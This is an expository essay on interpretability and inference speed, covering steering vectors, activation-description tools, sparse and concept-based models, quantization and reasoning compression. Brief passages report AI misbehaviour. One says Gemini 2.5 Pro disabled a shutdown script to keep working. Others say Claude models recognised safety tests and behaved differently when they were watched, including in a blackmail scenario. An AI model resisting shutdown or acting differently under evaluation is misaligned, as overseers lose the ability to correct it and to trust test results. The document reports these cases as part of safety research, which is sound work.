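A probe leaves activations unchanged, but an engineer can also save tokens by altering them. In their 2026 survey of applied interpretability, Zhang and colleagues list vector arithmetic as one of three main ways to intervene on a model. The basic operation is

new activation = a + cv

where v is a fixed vector and c sets its strength. To shorten reasoning, an engineer might record activations while a model processes concise and long-winded solutions to the same problems, and use the difference between the two averages as v. Adding it takes about as much arithmetic as a linear probe, so nearly every token it removes is a net saving. It could also make the model skip steps it needs, so a fair test would measure accuracy on hard problems and compare the vector with a plain instruction to be brief.

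A vector might also replace examples in a prompt. Ten worked examples of 200 tokens each add 2,000 tokens, which take up about 0.66 gigabytes of cache in Llama 3 70B. If every request uses the same examples, an operator can process them once and reuse the stored keys and values, but the model must still attend to them at every step, which a vector would also avoid.

In 2023, Todd and colleagues found that a few attention heads carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite. They summed the average outputs of those heads to make a vector, and adding it to the activations could make the model perform the task without examples. They found the heads by measuring their causal effect on the answer, so making this vector requires some knowledge of how the model works. By contrast, making a vector by subtracting one average from another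 requires only two labelled sets of text, much like training a probe.

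## How explanation and speed work against each other

Running a linear probe alongside a model takes almost no extra computation, but the probe produces only a number. Explanations that people can read take much more computation. Some methods that speed up a model also remove or damage what a reader would use to explain its output.

### The cost of describing an answer

A natural language autoencoder describes one activation at a time, and the half that writes the descriptions is a language model as large as the one under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that this half generates about 500 tokens per activation. The table shows the effect for a 1,000-token answer, both at that length and if descriptions were only 150 tokens long.

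| Tokens described | Length of each description | Tokens generated | Compared with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 500 | 500,000 | 500 times |
| All 1,000 | 150 | 150,000 | 150 times |
| 50 | 500 | 25,000 | 25 times |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 5 times |

The descriptions don't depend on one another, so a system can write them all at once. On a TPU v5e, about 240 tokens can share each fetch of the weights. Ignoring the caches, writing 1,000 descriptions of 500 tokens each would then take about twice as long as writing the answer for a single user. A user might accept that wait, but the chips could have served hundreds of other people in the same time.

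Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone ran for a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, lets researchers request descriptions for up to 16 tokens at a time, with a default limit of 120 requests an hour, so describing every token of a 1,000-token answer uses more than half of the hourly limit.

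Describing only a few tokens takes much less compute, but the operator has to choose the right ones. If the informative passage is 30 tokens long in an answer of 3,000, a random sample of 50 tokens would include none of it about 60 per cent of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had this problem when they sampled 50 tokens per transcript to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was being tested. In a test that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed this awareness less often than the model's own text did, apparently because the model mentioned it only in a small part of a long response. Better sampling might not have been enough, since even the descriptions of tokens next to that part didn't mention it.

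Researchers sometimes know which tokens to describe. In the search for a planted motive, the useful descriptions appeared most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. Describing that token takes 500 tokens, half as many as a 1,000-token answer.

With sparse autoencoders, researchers label each feature once and then reuse the label. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Once the features are labelled, finding the active ones takes one matrix multiplication per token. With a dictionary of 65,536 features at one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, this would add less than 1 per cent to the arithmetic of generating a token.

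An operator can also wait until somebody asks for an explanation. If one answer in 10,000 gets a full description that takes 500 times as much compute as the answer itself, the average compute per answer rises by only 5 per cent. Until then, the operator can store just the text, and later run it through the same model again to recover the activations. Storing the residual stream from all 80 layers of Llama 3 70B instead would take four times as much memory as the key-value cache. Waiting works for complaints and audits, but it doesn't help a user who needs to know whether to trust an answer before acting on it.

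### Models with very few connections

Developers could instead train a model to be easier to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to do this with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

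The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other component frozen at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about one sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well. One circuit, which decides whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark, has only 12 components and 9 connections. Early components detect the opening mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

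Another circuit determines how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The prediction was correct, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Few explanations in this field have led to such a specific prediction about a model's mistakes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

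Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Nearly all of a sparse model's weights are zero, but graphics processors can't easily skip the zeros. They get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, fetched from consecutive places in memory. If the nonzero weights are scattered, the processor can either multiply whole blocks, which at this level of sparsity means about 1,000 multiplications for each useful one, or pick out individual weights and use its general-purpose units, which are much slower.

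On an NVIDIA H100, the block-multiplying units perform about 989 trillion operations a second and the other units about 60 trillion. By that ratio, computing with only the nonzero weights should be faster than multiplying whole blocks once fewer than 6 per cent of weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below 1 per cent. They argue that sparse models couldn't match the efficiency of dense ones even on a chip designed for them, because the wiring needed to send any weight to any arithmetic unit takes up space.

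They therefore don't expect to build frontier models this way. One alternative they propose is to keep the dense model and train a sparse one alongside it, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two. In a four-layer test, they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. Users would get the dense model's speed while researchers studied the sparse one, but the researchers would have to check that the two models work in the same way.

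### A model with named concepts

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, gives up much less speed and explains much less of the computation. In Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), it announced a model with 8 billion weights that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to named concepts and to similar training data. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the concepts work. Between the last layer and the output matrix, the model splits its final vector h into three parts:

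h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for about 33,000 labelled concepts, u is a weighted sum of vectors for a larger number of unlabelled concepts, and ε is the remainder. Each possible token's score is the sum of contributions from these same parts, so the software can calculate exactly how much each concept added to the score. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the concepts that contributed most to part of the answer included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

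The concept module makes up 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's weights, so it should slow the model only slightly. Guide Labs also had to label 1.5 trillion tokens of text with concepts, which added roughly 3 per cent to the training computation. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison can't separate the effect of the concepts from that of less training, so Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without the module. The module reduced their performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale.

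A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts don't drive its decisions. The formula gives this objection some support, because ε is defined as the remainder, so the three parts would add up exactly even if the concepts were meaningless. Guide Labs randomly drops ε during training to make the model rely on the concepts. But its measure of the concepts' contribution also counts the unlabelled ones, which a reader can't interpret without further work.

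Even correct labels explain only the last step. The user learns that "Risk and Danger" made certain words more likely, but not why the layers below activated that concept. Guide Labs acknowledges that its guarantee doesn't cover every neuron or attention head. The sparse models have the opposite trade-off, since researchers can trace some of their circuits from input to output, but the models are impractical as products.

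### What quantization does to a model's explanations

Quantization is probably the most common way to make a model cheaper to run, so it matters whether a quantized model can still explain its outputs. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) compared six models at full precision with versions quantized to 8 or 4 bits. In one test, they biased the examples in the prompt towards a particular answer and counted an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't reflect that bias. The table shows the share of faithful explanations on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes are ways of quantizing a model's weights.

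| Model | Full precision | GPTQ, 4 bits | AWQ | bitsandbytes, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.2% | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 90.0% | 41.8% | 93.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93.0% | 93.6% | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.6% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.6% | 50.8% | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% | 83.4% |

Most of the changes are small, and some are improvements. Across all the tests, the faithfulness of written explanations fell by an average of 3.9 per cent. But one quantized version of Qwen2.5 14B lost more than half its score and did about as badly on two other datasets. The other two quantized versions in the table did slightly better than the original, so the problem seems to be specific to that version rather than to low precision generally. On a second measure, which compares the words that influenced the answer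 with those that influenced the explanation, the same version scored as more faithful than the original, so an operator who relied on either this measure or the average would have missed the problem.

Wang and colleagues also asked 48 people to rate explanations from three of the Qwen models. They rated the quantized models' explanations up to 8.5 per cent less coherent and trustworthy. Language models that rated the same explanations did not reliably agree with the people, so an automated check may not detect the difference.

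Quantization can even improve explanations by making room for a larger model. At 4 bits, the weights of Qwen2.5 72B take up about 36 gigabytes, compared with 64 for the 32B model at 16 bits. The quantized 72B model gave more faithful explanations on two of the three datasets. For a fixed amount of memory, a large quantized model may therefore be a better choice than a small one at full precision.

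Removing layers is likely to be more harmful. The researchers who removed layers from Qwen3-8B did not score the faithfulness of its reasoning, but the model produced repetitive text that explains very little. Compression can also affect tools that read activations, because researchers train these tools on the original model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their autoencoders seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they didn't study this carefully. Fine-tuning leaves the layers in place, so the autoencoders may not transfer as well to a model with some layers removed.

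### Shorter and unwritten reasoning

Written reasoning is slow to generate, so developers may shorten it or skip it. Shortening it doesn't always make the answer harder to explain. If a probe stops the model once its answer is settled, most of the text it would have gone on to write would have had little influence on that answer. Training a model to write tersely throughout is riskier, because the model may leave out steps that affected the answer, and longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor.

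A model can also reason without producing any text. In one design, the system feeds the model's final vector back in as the next input instead of converting it into a token. In another, called recurrent depth, the model runs the same layers repeatedly, as GPT-6 Astra reportedly does. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 131,072 bits. Passing vectors forward may therefore let the model take fewer steps, but a person can't read them.

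Researchers could try to recover the missing text from the activations. But if one internal step replaces ten written tokens, a 500-token description of that step uses fifty times as many tokens as the model saved, and it may be wrong. The Jacobian lens takes much less compute, but it produces a list of words rather than an argument. Unwritten reasoning therefore saves the most when nobody needs to check how the model reached its answer.

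### Sparsity that might serve both aims

Using only a few of a model's parts for each token could also help both explanation and speed, because there is less to explain and less to compute. Mixture-of-experts models already work this way. In each layer, a small router sends the token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and the model combines their outputs. Each expert is a dense block of weights, so chips can process it efficiently.

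*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) argues that layers are easier to interpret if they are wide and only a few of their neurons are active at once, and proposes a mixture-of-experts layer with both properties. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in mixture-of-experts models respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in dense models. Each expert also receives only a subset of related tokens, so the paper proposes interpreting whole experts instead of single neurons. The system has to compute the router's choices anyway, so recording them adds almost no computation. But knowing which expert processed a token doesn't show how that expert affected the answer, so researchers would still need to disable the expert and see what changes.

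These results concern interpretability, while the case for speed usually rests on the number of experts active for each token. Batching makes that count misleading, as it does with skipped layers. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and uses four for each token. Generating a token for one user requires a sixteenth of the layer's expert weights, but generating one for each of sixteen users at the same time requires about 64 per cent of them if the tokens are routed independently. A convincing test would measure time per token and circuit size in the same model, and compare both with a dense model of equal quality.

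Sparse attention offers a similar benefit. DeepSeek-V3.2 attends to only a small selection of past tokens at each step, so anyone tracing an answer through a long document can rule out direct influence from the rest in that layer. A skipped token may still have affected the answer indirectly, through another token that had attended to it earlier.

Chips work best with large, regular blocks of weights, but the clearest explanations so far come from models with a few scattered connections. Gao and colleagues hope to combine the two in a mixture-of-experts model whose experts are themselves sparse. The router would let the chip skip whole experts, but the chip would still handle the scattered weights inside each remaining expert as inefficiently as before.

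## Whether understanding the model produced the gains

The inventors of many speed-up methods cite research on what happens inside models, but a method can cite a finding without depending on it. To credit interpretability with a gain in speed, someone has to show four things:

- Researchers studied a model's internals and found a fact.
- Engineers built a method that uses the fact.
- Without the research, the method would have come later or not at all.
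- The method does better than the best alternative that doesn't use the fact.

Papers usually document the finding and the method. We can't test directly whether the method would have been developed without the finding, but we can check whether other people developed it another way, and when.

### Attention sinks

The StreamingLLM paper, posted in September 2023, reported attention sinks found by examining attention weights. Han and colleagues had posted a similar method, LM-Infinite, a month earlier. Evan Miller proposed off-by-one attention in July of that year, and Bondarenko and colleagues proposed gated attention in June. If one of these groups had not done this work, progress would probably have been delayed by a few weeks.

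This takes little credit away from interpretability in general, because all four started from odd behaviour inside models. A stronger reason for doubt is that the mathematical device is older than the explanation. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, had for years included an option to add an all-zero key and value to an attention block. A zero key always scores 0, which adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator of the softmax, exactly as Miller proposed. The research gave developers a reason to use a device that already existed.

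DuoAttention clearly beat other ways of discarding cache entries, but the paper does not compare it with a model trained to select its own tokens, such as DeepSeek's. Qwen's gate improved quality, but the team found it by comparing variants and explained it afterwards.

Findings about heads can also help engineers avoid serious mistakes. An engineer who knows that a few heads look up details, and that chains of thought depend on those heads, will test a smaller cache on long reasoning before deploying it. This benefit would not appear in a table of speed-ups.

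### Layer removal and probes

When Sharkey and colleagues suggested that interpretability could speed up inference, they cited work on removing deep layers, on linear shortcuts past layers and on neurons that are never active. Removing layers is an older idea. In 2016 Veit and colleagues, trying to explain why image classifiers like these work, deleted single layers from trained ones and found that most deletions did little harm. In 2019 Fan and colleagues randomly dropped layers while training language models, so that an operator could later choose how many to run. Interpretability deserves some credit for the idea because of Veit and colleagues' aim, but the later methods rely mostly on each layer adding its output to a running total, which is clear from the architecture alone.

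Layer removal also compares poorly with other methods of speeding up models. Removing a quarter of the layers made models about 1.3 times as fast but badly damaged their ability to generate text. GPTQ, a general quantization method, made a 175-billion-weight model more than three times as fast with little loss of accuracy, according to the 2022 paper that introduced it.

Probes, by contrast, do well against the alternative. Anthropic's weapons classifier used about an eighth of the compute after a probe replaced a small language model in its first stage. It is much less clear that anyone needed interpretability research to think of probes. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study the layers of a network, but engineers were already training simple classifiers on networks' internal features. In 2014, for example, Razavian and colleagues did this with an image network and matched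 or beat many specialized systems. An engineer who wanted a monitor that used little compute might well have tried the same thing without ever reading a paper on interpretability.

Interpretability researchers can still claim credit for practical knowledge, such as which layers to read and how a probe can end up detecting a single word. That knowledge is real, but it is hard to tell when it was gained or how much it contributed. The saving is also in monitoring, so the model itself doesn't answer any faster.

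### Methods that need no account of the model

The strongest competitors treat the model as a function to approximate or a program to schedule. In speculative decoding, which Leviathan and colleagues described in 2022, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model gives a proposed token probability p and the draft model gave it q, the system accepts the token with probability

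min(1, p ÷ q)

At the first rejection, the system discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement from the tokens whose probability the draft model underestimated, weighted by the size of the underestimate. The output has exactly the same distribution as text from the large model alone. The method saves time because generation for a few users is limited by memory, so checking five tokens takes about as long as generating one.

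If each of k proposals has an independent chance a of acceptance, one pass of the large model yields on average

(1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

tokens. With four proposals and an 80 per cent chance of acceptance, this is 3.4 tokens. If each draft token takes 5 per cent as long as a pass of the large model, the system is about 2.8 times as fast.

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. The table compares these two methods, as well as general quantization and a mixture-of-experts model, with two methods that draw on the study of heads or layers. The figures come from different models and machines, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

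| Method | Example | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding | T5-XXL, 2022 | 2 to 3 times as fast, same output distribution |
| General quantization | GPTQ on OPT-175B | 3.25 to 4.5 times as fast, little loss |
| Distillation | DistilBERT, 2019 | 1.6 times as fast, 97% of the original's score |
| Mixture of experts | gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 of 117 billion weights used per token |
| Full cache for some heads | DuoAttention | up to 1.5 or 2.2 times as fast on long contexts |
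| Removing a quarter of layers | Llama 3.1 8B | about 1.3 times as fast, large loss in generation |

Early exit is more useful inside speculative decoding. In LayerSkip (2024), Elhoushi and colleagues at Meta used a model's own early layers to draft tokens and its remaining layers to check them, which made generation up to 2.16 times as fast. A wrong guess from an early layer slows generation but does not end up in the text. The drafts are good enough to use because the right token is often in place before the last layer, which is the observation behind the logit lens. But Elhoushi and colleagues also had to train the model so that its early layers predicted well. In a similar method from 2023, Zhang and colleagues used an automated search to choose which layers to skip while drafting, without any account of what those layers did.

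### Gains that don't add up

If an operator already uses several of these methods, the gain from adding another depends on what is left to save. For one user of Llama 3 70B with 128,000 tokens of context, the chip reads 140 gigabytes of weights and 42 gigabytes of cache at each step. Giving half the heads a short cache halves the cache, whatever its size, and the table shows the most that could be gained by doing this.

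| Already in use | Read per step before | Read per step after | Extra speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 182 GB | 161 GB | 13% |
| 4-bit cache | 150.5 GB | 145.3 GB | 4% |
| 4-bit weights | 77 GB | 56 GB | 38% |
| 4-bit weights and cache | 45.5 GB | 40.3 GB | 13% |

The gain from the same change ranges from 4 to 38 per cent, depending on which other optimizations are already in use. Quantizing the cache first leaves little for the change to save, while quantizing the weights increases the cache's share of memory use, so the change helps more. Speculative decoding and batching compete with each other more directly, because both use arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. Multiplying together the speed-ups from separate papers can therefore overstate what a real system would achieve.

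### The fall in prices

Falling prices are a rough measure of how much these contributions matter. In March 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50. The fastest declines covered short recent periods, so they may not have lasted. In a paper of late 2025, Gundlach and colleagues used a larger set of prices and estimated a fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They then adjusted for cheaper hardware and used only open models, to limit the effect of changing profit margins, and attributed about a factor of 3 a year to better algorithms.

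At that rate, a method that makes generation 1.5 times as fast equals a little over four months of ordinary progress. That is a respectable result for one paper but a small part of the total improvement. Smaller models have also become much better. According to Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025, the smallest model to score above 60 per cent on MMLU had 540 billion weights in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. None of these estimates isolates a share for interpretability, and any share would be hard to measure because companies rarely publish everything they did to make a model cheaper.

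### The case against the mechanistic programme

If interpretability has contributed only modestly to speed, one explanation is that the field is young. Sharkey and colleagues took this view in January 2025. They acknowledged that few of the field's tools were in practical use and asked for comparisons with methods from outside it. Their argument is about what a mature science of neural networks might allow, so modest results so far don't refute it, but they also give engineers little reason to wait for that science.

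Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the difficulty is permanent. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but people want an explanation they can hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph or less than a kilobyte. If such an explanation existed, they write, the model itself could probably be made "orders of magnitude more efficient". They take this as a sign that no such explanation exists. On this view, if people could fully understand a model, they could replace it with a far smaller one.

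The argument is persuasive about explaining an entire model, but a short description is not necessarily a fast program. "Search every possible continuation of the game and pick the best move" describes a perfect chess player in one sentence, but no computer could run it. The argument also has less force against explanations of single answers. An explanation of why a model wrote "Austin" can be short because it leaves out what the model has learned about other subjects. The weights it leaves out still can't be deleted, because the model uses them for other prompts.

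Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that a compressed account loses the edge cases, where risks often arise. The same is true of compressed models, which kept their exam scores when shortened but failed at arithmetic and long answers. In both cases, an average score doesn't show the damage.

Their other evidence is weaker than it looked in 2025. They note that models often behave much the same after whole layers are removed, but later tests of generation showed that removing even two layers can ruin a reasoning model. They took the earlier results to mean that single components offer less insight than the organization between them, and they recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons. Probes and added vectors fit that recommendation and have been among the more useful tools.

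In a recent essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes the working hypothesis that most neurons can be understood directly, in models with up to trillions of weights. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The last layer of InceptionV1, an image model that shaped the field, had almost no interpretable neurons. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent became easy to interpret.

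*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that, in related work from Goodfire, removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in mixture-of-experts models raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. Skipping those activations could speed up inference, but a system has to compute or predict activations to know which are weakest. Under a scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, in which loss falls with the 0.05 power of training compute, making up the 2.9 per cent would also take about 1.8 times as much training compute. The result is more promising for explanation, because a reader would have far fewer active neurons to consider.

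### What the laboratories changed

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says it had been disappointed by progress on that goal, including its own. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on concrete tasks. Ambitious reverse-engineering remains "one bet among several", to be judged by what it achieves on such tasks.

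The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in safety tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. When researchers subtracted a vector that represented being tested, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8 per cent of the time. The vector that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda called these "incredibly stupid methods" and praised the result.

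Google DeepMind doesn't count this as mechanistic interpretability, because the main result was an application and not a better understanding of the model. It credits the skill of working with model internals, which people acquired while trying to understand networks. This is probably also the field's best claim to credit for the gains from probes. People learned to read and alter activations through years of trying to explain models, even where the explanations went unused.

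The new approach to explaining outputs starts with the method that takes the least effort. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how a team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's chain of thought and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They formed and tested this explanation without examining the model's activations.

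That worked because the written reasoning was informative. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gave the decline of such reasoning as a reason to invest in tools for examining a model's internals. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models misbehaved, and these investigations often depend on identifying which factors drove the model's decision. Anthropic's team had also shifted from seeking a complete account of how networks work to research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

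Explaining outputs is more central to Anthropic's work than before, though the explanations are for investigators and safety staff, not the person who asked the question. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activations into text is proving tractable. Tools that do this already support production monitors but aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

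Neither laboratory lists faster inference among its main aims. This is some evidence about where researchers with the best access expect interpretability to be useful, but they chose their problems with safety in mind, and a team working for data centre operators might choose differently.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that a field run this way stops producing understanding. Interpretability methods have extra overhead and must still beat black-box methods that don't, so only work that passes this comparison survives. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post complained more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but replies that a task can test understanding, for instance by requiring someone to predict which small change to a prompt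 will stop a behaviour.

That reply works well for explanation, since a correct account of an output should lead to correct predictions. But early tools for explaining models may look worse than a good prompt for years before they find anything new. The objection hardly applies to speed, because the goal there is to save time and money.

### Whether a faster model is a good outcome

Some people who worry about advanced AI would consider faster inference harmful. It makes models cheaper to run, so more people can use capable models and each model can reason for longer. It also speeds up training, because reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate answers for scoring. Safety researchers who publish ways to speed up inference may therefore shorten the time available to make AI safe.

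In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Hobbhahn and Chan found no general answer to the question in their title. They argued that the decision should depend on how much a finding helps alignment compared with how easily others could use it to build stronger models. They suggested showing risky work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. Segerie was more pessimistic in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He doubted that the methods were much use in practice, and remarked that he had never seen anybody in industry use GradCAM, a popular way of highlighting parts of an image. He also thought that real progress in understanding how networks represent information could do more for capabilities than for safety, which is compatible with his first complaint only if most of the harm is still to come.

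The usual test case is H3, a state space model that Fu, Dao and colleagues published in late 2022. State space models carry forward a fixed-size summary of the text instead of attending to every past token. They therefore need no growing cache, but at the time they predicted language less well than transformers. Anthropic researchers had earlier described induction heads, which are attention heads that find a previous occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Fu and colleagues turned this into a test in which a model reads a string of random symbols, with one special symbol appearing twice, and has to repeat whatever followed that symbol the first time. An earlier state space model succeeded in 36 per cent of cases, while attention succeeded in all of them.

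They then designed a layer that could pass the test:

output = Q × S₂(S₁(K) × V)

Q, K and V act roughly as queries, keys and values, and are multiplied element by element. S₁ shifts the keys by one token, so each key is multiplied by the value of the next token. S₂ accumulates these products over the text, and multiplying by Q picks out the one that matches the current token. H3 scored 100 per cent. A small hybrid with two ordinary attention layers predicted text better than a transformer of the same size, and hybrids generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

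A finding about model internals shaped H3's design more directly than in most of the speed methods. Mamba, a more influential model from 2023, built on H3's layer and also used the induction test. Several open models now combine Mamba-type layers with a few attention layers. Sharkey and colleagues cite H3 as an example of how interpretability can help people build better components, but the case also gives reason for caution about the field.

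The effect is still easy to overstate. Fu and colleagues also used a second test, associative recall, which researchers had used since at least 2016, before transformers existed. That test exposes much the same weakness, so they might have reached a similar layer without the research on induction heads. The speed comes from the state space design, which engineers had developed separately. Most of the fall in prices since then has other causes.

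Defenders of publication can say that interpretability has had only small effects on capabilities. But they can't also give it much credit for making models faster, because faster inference is one of those effects. A small effect so far also doesn't show that a much more successful science of interpretability would have a small effect. The worry extends beyond speed, too. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses. Better explanations would remove that obstacle, and AI would spread further.

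The other defence, that the same knowledge serves safety, is stronger in some cases than in others. Cheaper probes let a company screen every conversation for requests about weapons, and they do little to make a model more capable. Induction heads helped researchers understand how models learn from their prompts and also design H3. Knowing which activations to keep at high precision mainly saves money. By Hobbhahn and Chan's standard, the probes are the easiest of these to justify publishing and the quantization findings the hardest, although general-purpose quantization had already achieved most of that saving without them.
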